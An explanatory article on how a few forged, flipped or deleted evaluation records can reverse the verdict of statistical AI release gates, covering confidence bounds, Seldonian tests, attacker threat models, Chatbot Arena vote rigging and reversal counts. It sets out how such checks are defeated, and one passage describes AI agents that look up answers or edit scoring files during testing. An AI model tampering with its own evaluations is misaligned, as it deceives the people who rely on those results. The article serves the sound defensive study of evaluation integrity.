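# How a few corrupted evaluation records can change the verdict of a statistical safety test

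## Release gates as statistical tests

A release gate is a rule that lets a developer ship an AI system only if its evaluation results pass a specified test. A statistical test guarantees that a system that is too harmful has at most a small, known probability of passing. This guarantee depends on the evaluation results being genuine. A few forged, altered or deleted results can change the verdict from "hold" to "release" even if the system stays the same, and the number needed depends on the kind of test.

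The test's input is a set of records, each consisting of one evaluated case and its outcome. In a safety evaluation, a record is typically a prompt, the system's answer, and a grade of "safe" or "harmful" from a person or another model. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies public rankings of AI models, where a record is one comparison of two models and its result.

An evaluation record can be a prompt or a single answer, and the two can give different failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses an example from the model card (the developer's published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 answers, and the card does not report how many of those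 were harmful. Four in 328 is the rate per prompt. Because users receive answers, a release decision would be better based on the rate per answer, which outside readers cannot calculate from the card.

The evaluator keeps some records, called held-out records, apart from training and model selection and uses them only for the final test. If a developer tunes a system until it refuses a particular set of prompts, the harm rate on those prompts no longer estimates the harm rate on fresh ones, and no formula applied afterwards can correct this.

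### From records to a verdict

The null hypothesis of a release gate is that the system is unsafe, meaning that its true harm rate is above a threshold τ, the highest rate the gate is meant to allow. This hypothesis stands until the data are strong enough to reject it, and rejecting it means releasing the system. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses the same setup for the release of a single AI-generated result, such as a program.

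Quality-control tests, unlike release gates, can place the burden of proof on showing that the product is defective. In a worked example from the US standards institute NIST, the null hypothesis is that at most 10% of the items are defective. The lower confidence bound is 9.6%, below 10%, so the null hypothesis is not rejected. With too little data, a test like this tends to pass the product, whereas a release gate tends to hold the system back, which is the better default if the potential harm is serious.

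The gate can err in two ways. A false release lets through a system that violates the threshold, and a false hold blocks one that meets it. The error level δ is the largest probability of false release that the test allows on genuine records. Typical values are 5% and 1%. (Khosravi and Huo write α for it.)

Most such tests use a one-sided confidence bound. The evaluator calculates an upper bound U on the harm rate from the records, using a method that gives a value below the true rate with probability at most δ. The system passes if U is no higher than τ. If the system is unsafe, its true rate is above τ, so it can pass only if U is below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ. When the records measure performance instead of harm, the evaluator calculates a lower bound and requires it to be at least τ.

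Two recipes for the bound matter here. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality and covers any independent outcomes between 0 and 1, including graded severity scores. If the true mean is μ and an evaluator averages n outcomes, the probability that the average falls short of μ by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

$$U = \bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

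where x̄ is the observed average. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), analyse the mirror image, a lower bound on performance. Their safety test passes when that lower bound reaches the performance of the system already in use.

The second recipe is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It applies when every outcome is either harmful or safe. Having seen x harmful outcomes in n records, the evaluator looks for the harm rate at which a count that low would have probability exactly δ:

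$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

"Exact" here means that the lowest probability of covering the true rate, over all possible true rates, equals the stated confidence level (Scholz, 2007). The chance of error is therefore at most δ, and often less.

With no harmful outcomes, the sum has a single term, (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives U = 1 − δ^(1/n). At δ = 5% this is close to 3/n, the "rule of three", because ln 20 is 2.996. The standards body ASTM has a written practice for this situation, in which an inspector finds no defects in a sample and wants an upper bound on the defect rate.

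AI researchers have begun to use Clopper–Pearson bounds too. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) feeds one-sided 95% bounds into a decision rule that its authors sealed in advance. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, a check for false admissions found none among 20 components. The exact upper limit for 0 in 20 is 13.9%, which is below the 20% tolerance the authors had fixed beforehand, so the protocol returned "safety confirmed". This is weak evidence in absolute terms, because finding no false admissions among 20 components is compatible with a true rate of one in eight.

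### A gate with 300 records

If a gate allows a harm rate of at most 1%, with δ = 5%, how many records with no harmful outcomes does it need?

Suppose the system sits right at the limit, with a true harm rate of 1%. Each record then comes out safe with probability 0.99, and n independent records all come out safe with probability 0.99ⁿ. The evaluator needs this to be no more than 0.05:

- 0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.05004, just too high
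- 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.04954, just low enough

So a system passes the gate if it has no harmful outcomes in 299 or more records. Kaur gets the same minimum. A system with a harm rate above 1% is even less likely to pass than one at exactly 1%, so the 5% limit holds for every unsafe system. With 300 records, a system with a 1% harm rate has a 4.90% chance of passing, and observing no harmful outcomes gives an upper bound of 0.994% on the harm rate.

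One harmful outcome in 300 changes the verdict. A system at the limit would show no harmful outcome or one with probability

$$0.99^{300} + 300 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{299} = 0.049 + 0.149 = 0.198$$

which is about four times what δ permits. The upper bound rises to 1.57% and the gate fails. The observed rate, one in 300, is only a third of the threshold, but the gate does not judge the observed rate. It asks whether a system at the limit could easily have produced the result, and one time in five it would have. To pass with one harmful outcome the evaluator needs 473 records, and with two, 628.

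The same arithmetic shows how likely systems of different quality are to pass the gate. A system's chance of passing is its chance of finishing the test with no recorded failures.

| True harm rate | Chance of passing with 300 records |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97.0% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The test holds back a system with half the permitted harm rate 78% of the time. This high rate of false holds results from the small sample, and it gives a developer with an acceptable system reason to be frustrated by a single bad grade.

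Hoeffding's bound is much looser on these data. With 300 records, the square-root term alone is 7.1 percentage points, so even if no record is harmful, the evaluator can conclude only that the harm rate is below 7.1%. To get under 1%, the evaluator needs 14,979 records with no harm, about fifty times as many as the exact bound requires. Hoeffding's inequality needs more records because it has to hold for every distribution on values between 0 and 1, including one where half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. Outcomes that are harmful 1% of the time vary much less than that, but the inequality doesn't take this lower variance into account.

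The exact bound also requires many prompts when harms are rarer. Kaur calculates that a threshold of 0.1% takes more than 2,995 prompts at the same error level. A system with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful responses 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. The same benchmark is more than large enough for a 1% threshold. How much a clean result means therefore depends on the threshold τ it is meant to support, and a gate that doesn't state τ has no defined error level.

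### The Seldonian design

So far the system under test has been a given. In practice a developer produces many candidates and wants to release the best one that is safe, and the search itself can spoil the test. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built a general framework around this problem. They named it "Seldonian" after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The framework places the requirement on the procedure that produces the system:

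$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the system it returns, and g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. If g is the harm rate minus τ, the formula describes the gate above. Only D is random, so the probability is over the datasets that the same honest process might have produced.

The usual way to meet the requirement is to split the data in two. The algorithm searches the first part for a candidate that performs well and looks likely to pass. It then tests that candidate once on the second part, using a confidence bound. If the candidate passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and any system already in use stays in place.

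The error bound δ holds only if the test is run once. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) explains why with two candidates. If an algorithm tests both on the same data and returns whichever passes, it errs whenever either test errs, so its error rate can reach 2δ. If fourteen candidates are all exactly at the limit of the 300-record gate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%.

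How to divide the data is more a matter of taste. The 2015 paper uses a fifth of the data for the search and the rest for the test. *Safety Test*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial, uses 40% for the search and 60% for the test, and describes the choice as arbitrary.

The main demonstration in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) concerns type 1 diabetes. The algorithm returns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that sets the insulin dose before a meal, and the undesirable behaviour is an increase in low blood sugar. Each record covers one day of a simulated patient's treatment under the old policy, so the algorithm has to reweight the records to estimate how a new policy would do. Over 200 simulated trials, Thomas and colleagues found that their algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and that it could improve on the initial policy with one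 to five months of data. A comparison algorithm without the safety constraint often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues call these simulator results proof of principle. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applied the framework to training language models.

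The choice of confidence bound matters as much here as in the simple gate. Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality in some algorithms and Student's t-test in others. The t-test needs fewer records but assumes that the average outcome is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. They call algorithms that use such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

The approximation can be poor for rare harms. In the 300-record gate, the t-based upper bound is exactly zero when no outcomes are harmful, because identical outcomes have no spread. With one harmful outcome the bound is 0.88%, so the gate passes, but with two it fails. A system at the 1% limit produces at most one harmful outcome in 300 records 19.8% of the time, so the gate's actual error level is nearly 20% instead of the nominal 5%, even without tampering.

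UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* states that the guarantee of the split design holds however the algorithm picks its candidate, so long as it does not use the test data to do so. Even if the search is biased or badly designed, the safety test will still reject an unsafe candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a strength, but it also means that the entire guarantee depends on the second part of the data, so corrupted records there bear directly on it.

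### What the error level covers

Setting δ = 5% limits the probability that an unsafe system passes the gate. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* distinguishes this from the share of released systems that are unsafe, which can be much higher. If developers submit 100 systems to the 300-record gate, 80 of them unsafe with harm rates just above 1% and 20 safe with a harm rate of 0.1%, about four of the unsafe systems and fifteen of the safe ones will pass. Roughly a fifth of the released systems are then unsafe, even though the gate has worked as designed.

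The calculation also assumes independent records. Benchmark authors often write a small number of templates and paraphrase them, and a system that handles one paraphrase safely will probably handle the others safely too. In the extreme case, 300 records might be ten paraphrases each of 30 templates, with all ten always getting the same grade. The evaluator then has 30 independent trials, and a system with a 1% harm rate passes 74% of the time. Real clustering is milder, but Kaur notes that any positive correlation within a family of prompts makes a result with no recorded harm more likely for the same harm rate.

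The bound also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. A system could be harmless on every type of request the evaluator sampled but harmful on a common type that the sample missed. Anyone who applies the result to deployment has to argue that the test prompts resemble real ones, and δ provides no evidence that they do.

Statisticians know these difficulties well and have partial remedies, such as models of clustered data. The assumption that the records are genuine gets less attention. Ozisik and Thomas point out that existing Seldonian methods in reinforcement learning rely on data free of errors, missing entries and malicious attacks. Khosravi and Huo make the same point about the confidence intervals used for public leaderboards.

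The 300-record gate uses this assumption to calculate the 4.9%, which is 0.99^300. Each factor of 0.99 is the chance that a system with a 1% harm rate gives a safe answer on one record. If someone has forged a record or overwritten its grade, that factor no longer applies, because they chose the grade regardless of how the system behaves. If someone has removed the harmful records before the count, the remaining ones are all safe, whatever the harm rate. The error level δ limits only the chance that an honest draw of records misses the harm.

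## Who can corrupt evaluation records, and what they are assumed to know

δ covers only honest draws of records, so a guarantee against corrupted records requires a threat model. To be precise enough for calculation, the threat model must specify which operations the attacker can perform, in which direction the attacker pushes the verdict, what the attacker knows, how many records the attacker can change, and whether the attacker gains control of records one at a time or in blocks. "Attacker" here includes a careless clerk or a faulty script as well as a saboteur.

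### Operations and direction

The possible operations are insertion, replacement and deletion. In an insertion, someone adds a record that the honest process never produced, such as a vote from a fake account on a public ranking. In a replacement, someone overwrites a genuine record, as when an annotator marks harmful answers as safe by prior agreement. Khosravi and Huo also count contaminated test items, which the developer trained the system on, as replacements. The system really gives the recorded answer to such an item, and the grade may be correct, but the outcome can differ from that of a system that had not been trained on it. In a deletion, someone removes a genuine record, as when an engineer drops a test case as "broken" after seeing the system fail it.

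These operations differ greatly in power. Suppose one record is harmful in the gate with 300 records and a 1% threshold, so the system fails. Flipping that record to "safe" leaves 300 clean records, and the system passes. Deleting it leaves 299, which is just enough to pass. An attacker who can only insert records has to add 173 forged safe ones, because a system with one harmful record needs 473 records in total to pass.

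Ozisik and Thomas study only corruption that leads to a false release. In their setting, a false release puts a worse policy in use, while a false hold only keeps a better policy from replacing the current one. That is a sensible priority, but false holds can also do harm. If the system in use causes harm that the new one would avoid, whoever blocks the new one prolongs that harm. If all 300 records are clean, a competitor or an annotator with a grudge can cause a false hold by changing just one grade.

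### Why treat a mistake as an attack

Ozisik and Thomas accept that errors in data are often accidental. One of their examples is sepsis treatment, where researchers have trained policies on data extracted from doctors' handwritten notes. In a busy intensive care unit, some notes go missing, and others may name the wrong drug or patient. Ozisik and Thomas still model such errors as an attack. A guarantee that holds for every possible way of corrupting k records also holds when k records are corrupted by accident, without anyone having to estimate how often doctors write down the wrong drug.

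A guarantee against an attacker also covers an accident only if the accident changes the records in a way the threat model allows. For example, a guarantee against ten inserted records doesn't cover a script that loses ten genuine ones.

The worst case can also be far from the typical one. A NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas objected that it is hard to tell how much worse the modelled attack is than realistic data problems, and therefore whether the defence is worth the effort. In the 300-record gate, random mistakes and attacks tend to have opposite effects. Suppose the system has a harm rate of 1% and the graders reverse 1% of all grades at random. About three records are truly harmful and 297 are safe, so on average the graders mark about three safe records as harmful and only 0.03 harmful records as safe. Such mistakes mostly cause false holds, whereas an attacker who wants a release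 would change only the harmful records.

Grading mistakes are not always random, however. A grader who fails to recognise one type of harm will mark all of it as safe, which has the same effect on the verdict as doing so on purpose. This sort of accident is the best reason to keep the worst-case model.

### What the attacker has seen

Khosravi and Huo sort attackers into three classes by what they have seen when they act.

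A predictable attacker decides whether to corrupt a record, and what to write in it, before the honest process has produced the record's true value. Anyone who inserts forged records is a predictable attacker, because a forged record has no true value. An annotator who marks every tenth answer "safe" without reading it is also a predictable attacker.

A value-dependent attacker sees each record's true value, then decides whether to overwrite it before the next record arrives. An example is an annotator who reads each answer and changes the grade only when the answer is harmful.

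An offline attacker, such as someone with write access to a finished results file, sees the whole sequence of true values before changing anything. Khosravi and Huo also classify as offline a developer who knows every item of a public benchmark in advance and can choose which to train on.

Attackers of every class also watch what the evaluator publishes and can use it to time their actions. The classes are nested, so a guarantee against offline attackers also holds against the other two.

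Older models in robust statistics draw the same distinction for data collected all at once. Under Huber contamination, outliers enter the population before anyone draws the sample, so the corruption can't depend on the sampled values. Strong contamination allows an adversary to inspect the finished sample and replace a fraction of it. The strong model is the right one for a release gate with a fixed set of held-out records whenever someone with an interest in the result can open the file before the test.

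Attackers may know both the data and the test. Ozisik and Thomas assume that theirs knows every input to the safety test: the dataset, the old and new policies, the old policy's performance, the type of confidence bound, the weighting method and the error level. For the 300-record gate, this would mean knowing τ, δ, the exact binomial bound and all 300 grades. This assumption is plausible because the developer usually knows the release rule and may have written it.

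### Replacement as removal plus addition

Ozisik and Thomas analyze an attacker who adds k records. They argue that the analysis also bears on replacement, because an attacker who replaces k records first picks k to remove and then must choose which k to add, which is the problem Ozisik and Thomas have already solved.

This is right about the added records but ignores the removed ones. The guarantee for added records assumes an honest sample to begin with, and the n − k records left after the removal are not an honest sample, because the attacker chose which to drop. Ozisik and Thomas say the two cases are related but don't claim they are equivalent.

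How much the omission matters depends on the test. Score each safe record 1 and each harmful record 0, and let x̄ be the average over n records. An attacker can raise the average by

$$\frac{k(1-\bar{x})}{n+k}\ \text{ by adding } k \text{ ones,}\qquad \frac{k}{n}\ \text{ by turning } k \text{ zeros into ones.}$$

When two well-matched models compete on a ranking and a win is recorded as 1, the average x̄ is about one half, and replacing a record is about twice as effective as inserting one. In the 300-record gate with one harmful record, x̄ is 299/300, and flipping the harmful record moves the average 301 times as far as adding a safe one. Ignoring replacement usually does little damage in the tests that Ozisik and Thomas study. Records there carry importance weights (multipliers that translate results under the old policy into estimates for the new one). If these weights can be large, a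 single forged record can outweigh many genuine ones, and removing an ordinary record first gains the attacker very little by comparison.

To reliably reverse the verdict of the 300-record gate by replacing one record, an attacker must know which record is harmful. An attacker who can see the grades can always find that record and overwrite it with "safe", while one who picks a record blindly has a 1 in 300 chance of hitting it.

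Khosravi and Huo prove a version of this for records that arrive one by one. Suppose two models are equally good, so that genuine records are wins or losses with equal probability, and an attacker turns the first B losses into wins. On average one genuine win precedes each loss, so the evaluator sees an unbroken run of about 2B wins. A calculation that allows for B forged wins still counts the other B as evidence that one model is better, although the losses that should have balanced them are gone. As B grows, the probability of a false claim approaches one. Khosravi and Huo conclude that an attacker is dangerous because it can act on observed values, and that seeing future values adds little. Their remedy is to make the allowance for each corrupted record roughly twice as large.

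### Budgets and units of control

The budget k is the number of records the attacker may change. Sometimes the evaluator knows it, as when a results file covers 441 of 500 tasks and so is missing 59 records. More often the evaluator can at best give an upper limit. Panacea, the more robust algorithm that Ozisik and Thomas propose, needs such a limit as an input, and another of their reviewers doubted that users in every field could supply a realistic one. A hospital that regularly checks its notes against pharmacy records might be able to set one, but the operator of a website with anonymous users would mostly be guessing.

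Khosravi and Huo put no limit on how many records an attacker can corrupt. No test is reliable if every record may be forged, so they make the claim conditional. The evaluator states that one model leads another unless more than a calculated number of records is corrupt, and readers judge whether that much corruption is plausible. Some earlier methods instead limit the rate of corruption at every step, which doesn't describe an attacker who corrupts all their records in one burst.

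A count of corrupted records can mislead, because one person may control many records. Khosravi and Huo warn that their tolerance is a number of records, not attackers, and that a single attacker can run many cheap accounts. In safety evaluations, one source often controls an even larger share of the records. If five annotators grade 60 records each, one bribed or confused annotator controls 60 of the 300. If one model grades everything, an error in its instructions can affect all 300. A verdict that withstands ten corrupted records may therefore not withstand one bad annotator. It makes more sense to set the budget in terms of who or what could be corrupted, such as "any one annotator", and then convert it to records using the largest number that any one of them controls.

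Counting corruption by the right unit, here the test item, can also lower the total. A benchmark with 15 models yields 105 pairs of models to compare, and each test item is used in every comparison. Khosravi and Huo count a contaminated item once, however many comparisons it changes.

### Through the pipeline

An evaluation typically begins with people writing test items. Staff can accidentally add near-duplicates or ambiguous prompts, and outside contributors can submit items that they expect the system to pass or fail. Contributors who have never tried their items on the system have to guess the outcomes. A developer who obtains the items can train the system on them, starting with those it gets wrong.

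When the system is run, the next stage, a wrong setting can affect every record at once. In 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred configuration, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts. A developer with an interest in the result can also submit a version of the system that differs from the one users will get.

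The evaluated system can itself corrupt records while it runs. An AI agent that can search the web and edit files may look up a solution instead of working it out, or change the files that determine its score. A threat model can include this behavior without settling whether the system intends anything. CAISI recommends preventing agents from editing files used in scoring, adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, and reviewing transcripts for violations of the task's rules.

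Logging errors can be large and still go unnoticed. When Khosravi and Huo collected published runs of SWE-bench Verified, they kept only those whose files covered all 500 tasks and agreed with the reported score. Three runs failed this check. The file for Gemini 3 Pro marked every task as unresolved, although the reported score was 69.6%, so 348 records were wrong. The file for Gemini 3.5 Flash lacked 59 tasks, and GPT-5.2-Codex had no file of individual results. Khosravi and Huo don't report the causes. An accident is the most likely explanation for the Gemini 3 Pro file, since it is hard to see who would gain from recording a model's every success as a failure. Any gate that used that file would have produced a false hold.

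Graders must read an answer before grading it, so anyone who corrupts grades is normally a value-dependent attacker. This applies to annotators, models that act as graders and scripts that check answers. Hiding which system gave an answer makes it harder for a grader to favour one developer, but does not prevent errors that affect all systems alike.

During aggregation, someone merges the files, drops duplicates, excludes faulty items and decides which runs count. This person can see all the outcomes at once and has the knowledge of an offline attacker. They would usually corrupt the records by deleting some, and each deletion may be defensible on its own. If the developer does this work, the party with the strongest interest in the verdict also knows the most and can change the verdict least conspicuously.

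### Rigged votes

The best-studied cases of manipulation involve public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attack on the ranking.

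The attacker must first identify which anonymous answers come from the target model. Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised a given model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker sends these prompts to the site, votes for the target model whenever the classifier recognises it, and otherwise abstains.

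In the simulation, 381 such votes moved the lowest-ranked model from 129th to 125th. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and pushing the top model down to second took 557. Low-ranked models are easier to move because they have fewer genuine votes. The lowest had 2,443, so the 381 forged votes equalled 16% of that number.

Finding chances to vote takes much more effort than voting. With 129 models, a given model appears in about 1.6% of the pairs, so the 381 votes required 24,000 interactions with the site. The published vote counts match this 1.6% so closely that they appear to leave out votes cast when the attacker mistakes another model for the target. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Huang and colleagues assumed, 24,000 interactions would produce more than a thousand such votes, so the number of forged records is probably higher than 381.

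Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method. Arena calculates all its scores together, using a statistical model in which the chance of a win depends on the difference between the two competitors' scores. A vote between two other models therefore also shifts the target's position, for instance by lowering a rival just above it. This lets an attacker use every interaction, and Min and colleagues improved rankings in simulation with only hundreds of them. They count every interaction as a vote, so this figure should be compared with Huang and colleagues' 24,000, not their 381. The strongest version of the attack needs the full record of past votes, while a weaker one needs only the published scores.

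Published scores also help an attacker hide. Huang and colleagues tested a defence that flags users whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking then easily evaded it. Publishing slightly altered scores made these attackers detectable, but also made the ranking less accurate.

All of this happened offline. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking, and it already had bot detection and other defences. The researchers estimated that without any defences, the main cost of the attack would be about $440 for training the classifiers. These studies show that forging votes is feasible and could be cheap, but they don't measure how often it happens. The numbers also don't apply to a release gate, where outsiders usually can't submit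 records and one changed grade can be enough to change the verdict.

### Private variants

A developer can also improve its leaderboard position without forging records. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private variants on the main ranking, or 43 including Arena's separate ranking for image tasks.

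Even if every vote in such a test is genuine, a developer can distort the result by withholding the scores of its other variants, which amounts to deleting whole blocks of records after seeing them. Each measured score includes some random error, and the highest of several scores is, on average, too high. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It received scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Chance could easily produce this gap, since each score was uncertain by about 21 points either way. If a developer submitted one model 27 times with independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average.

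Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing variants that really differ, but they give inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. They had no access to the final scores of other companies' private variants, so they could show that Meta was able to publish its best result but not that it did.

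Arena replied that all developers may test several variants, and that the selection bias vanishes quickly as new votes come in. According to The Decoder, Arena disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage. Arena also said that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this policy doesn't address the cherry-picking, since the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

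Arena is right that new votes reduce the bias that luck adds to a score. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after the release. If 2,000 earlier votes also stay in the count, about half the bias remains at that point, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive.

A release gate has no such correction, because it is applied once, to the records available. With 27 candidates at the limit instead of 14, the chance that at least one passes the 300-record gate rises from about 50% to about 74%. The developer could then submit the 300 records from a candidate that passed, all genuine, and leave out the 7,800 from the other runs.

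## How many changed records separate a result from the opposite verdict

Tampering can change a verdict only if the result was close enough to the test's threshold. The reversal count measures this closeness as the smallest number of record changes that would turn "hold" into "release" or the reverse, for one dataset and one stated test. To calculate it, an evaluator needs the records, the test and a list of allowed changes, but doesn't need to judge whether anyone has tampered with the records.

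The reversal count is closely related to the sample breakdown point in robust statistics, which is the smallest fraction of records that someone would have to overwrite to reverse a test's result on the data in hand (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026, *Fragility measures for typical cases*). Multiplying this fraction by the number of records, n, gives the reversal count for replacements. Both quantities describe a single dataset, so the probability of a false release, which concerns every dataset that the honest process might have produced, needs a separate calculation.

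### Counting for a pass/fail gate

Suppose a gate uses Hoeffding's bound and x of the n records are harmful. The upper bound U is then the observed rate x/n plus a margin that depends only on n and δ, and the gate holds the system because U is above τ. Flipping one harmful record to "safe" lowers x by one and leaves n alone, so U falls by exactly 1/n. After k flips the bound is U − k/n, and the system passes once this is no higher than τ, which means once k is at least n(U − τ). The reversal count is therefore

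$$k^{*}=\lceil n\,(U-\tau)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the other direction, turning a release into a hold means pushing U strictly above τ, which takes ⌊n(τ − U)⌋ + 1 flips from "safe" to "harmful", with the first term rounded down.

Suppose a milder kind of harm has a threshold of 10%, with δ = 5%, and 70 of 1,000 records are harmful. The margin is 3.87 percentage points, so U is 10.87% and the gate holds the system. U exceeds the threshold by 0.87 points, or 8.7 records out of 1,000, so nine flips are enough to reverse the verdict. They leave 61 harmful records and lower the bound to 9.97%.

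The formula can return more flips than there are harmful records to flip. For the gate with 300 records, a 1% threshold and one failure, it returns 20. No number of flips can change that verdict, because with only 300 records Hoeffding's bound stays above 1% even if every record is safe.

The exact binomial gate is simpler to count. For given n, τ and δ there is a largest number of failures c that the gate permits, namely the largest c for which

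$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\tau^{i}(1-\tau)^{n-i}\le\delta .$$

A system with x failures passes if x is at most c, the permitted number of failures. The reversal count is the smallest number of changed records that would reverse the verdict. If the system fails, the reversal count is x − c. If it passes, the count is c + 1 − x, the number of records that must be flipped to "harmful" to make it fail.

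With 1,000 records and a 10% threshold, the exact gate permits 84 failures. The Hoeffding gate holds the dataset with 70 failures, with a reversal count of nine, but the exact gate passes it with a reversal count of 15. The reversal count depends on the test as well as the records, so anyone who reports one has to name the test.

### One failure in 300 records

In the 300-record gate with a 1% threshold and one harmful record, flipping or deleting that record is enough to get the system released. Someone who can only insert forged safe records needs at least 173 of them. A system with a true harmful rate of exactly 1% has a 5.02% chance of producing at most one harmful record in 472, and this chance first falls below the 5% cutoff at 473 records, where it is 4.98%.

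A flip or a deletion removes the failure, while a forged safe record only dilutes it. The gap between the operations widens in an odd way when there are more failures:

| Harmful records in 300 | Flips needed | Deletions needed | Forged safe records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 173 |
| 2 | 2 | impossible | 328 |
| 3 | 3 | impossible | 473 |

Deletion alone can't produce a pass when there are two failures, because removing both leaves 298 records, one fewer than the test requires even when every record is clean. An attacker who can also insert records can delete both failures and add one forged clean record, which takes three changes instead of the 328 needed with insertion alone.

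If all 300 records are clean, flipping one is enough to cause a hold, and so is inserting one forged harmful record. Deleting two safe records also works, because the remaining 298 are too few for a release. Insertion is therefore as effective as any other operation for blocking a safe system, although it is nearly useless for getting an unsafe one released.

The 1% gate is an extreme case because failures are so rare in it. On the 1,000 records with a 10% threshold and Hoeffding's bound, the same reversal takes nine flips, ten deletions of harmful records or 108 forged safe records. For votes between two evenly matched models, one flip has the same effect as only about two forgeries, so across these cases a flip is equivalent to between 2 and 173 forgeries. A claim such as "this verdict withstands 100 corrupted records" therefore means little without the type of corruption. It might be true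 of a gate to which outsiders can submit new records, but the number would be 100 times too high for someone who can edit the results file.

### The fragility index in clinical trials

Medicine has the largest collection of reversal counts. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, proposed a "Fragility Index" for trials that compare two groups of patients on a yes/no outcome such as death. The p-value of such a trial is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. The index is the number of patients in the group with fewer events whose outcomes must be flipped from "no event" to "event", one at a time, before the p-value reaches 0.05. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small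 counts, gives the new p-value after each flip.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the fragility index with two invented trials. In the small one, one of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, against nine of 100 on placebo. In the large one, 200 of 4,000 patients on the drug have a heart attack, against 250 of 4,000 on placebo. Both trials have a p-value of 0.02. One more heart attack in the small trial's drug group raises its p-value to 0.06, so its index is 1. The same procedure gives the large trial an index of 9.

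They then calculated the index for 399 trials published in five leading general medical journals between 2004 and 2010, each with a significant result in its abstract. The median trial had 682 patients and 112 events. The median index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Forty trials had an index of zero, meaning that they were no longer significant once Fisher's test replaced the original analysis. The choice of test alone decided the verdict in these trials, as it did for the two gates above. Most of the forty original analyses had used the timing of events as well as their number.

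Later surveys found similar or lower numbers. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* (Itaya, Isobe and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 4 across 47 trials. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* gathered 18 surveys of orthopaedic subspecialties, whose medians ranged from 1 to 6.

Walsh and colleagues also compared the index with the number of patients the researchers lost contact with before learning their outcomes. In 53% of the trials that clearly reported this number, it was larger than the index. This does not necessarily mean that the missing patients could have reversed those results, although many later surveys in orthopaedics draw that conclusion.

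This comparison mixes up two operations, because finding a missing patient adds a record, whereas the index counts flipped outcomes in existing records. In *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024) work through a trial in which treatment succeeds for 40 of 50 patients in one group and 26 of 50 in the other. The p-value is 0.006 and the index is 4. Adding four missing patients with the least favourable outcomes raises the p-value only to 0.023, and it takes eight to make the result non-significant. They assume that both groups lost the same number of patients, so an uneven loss could require a different number. But their objection to the comparison is right, and it applies to AI evaluations too. If a results file lacks ten records, the relevant count is how many added records would reverse the verdict, and for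 a pass, the additions to worry about are harmful ones.

### Finding the decisive records

In a pass/fail gate, every harmful record has the same effect on the bound, so you can find the smallest set that reverses the verdict by counting. In a regression or a ranking, some records matter far more than others, and nobody can tell by looking which small group would reverse the result. Trying every group is impractical, because a dataset of 400 records has about a billion subsets of four, and checking them at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

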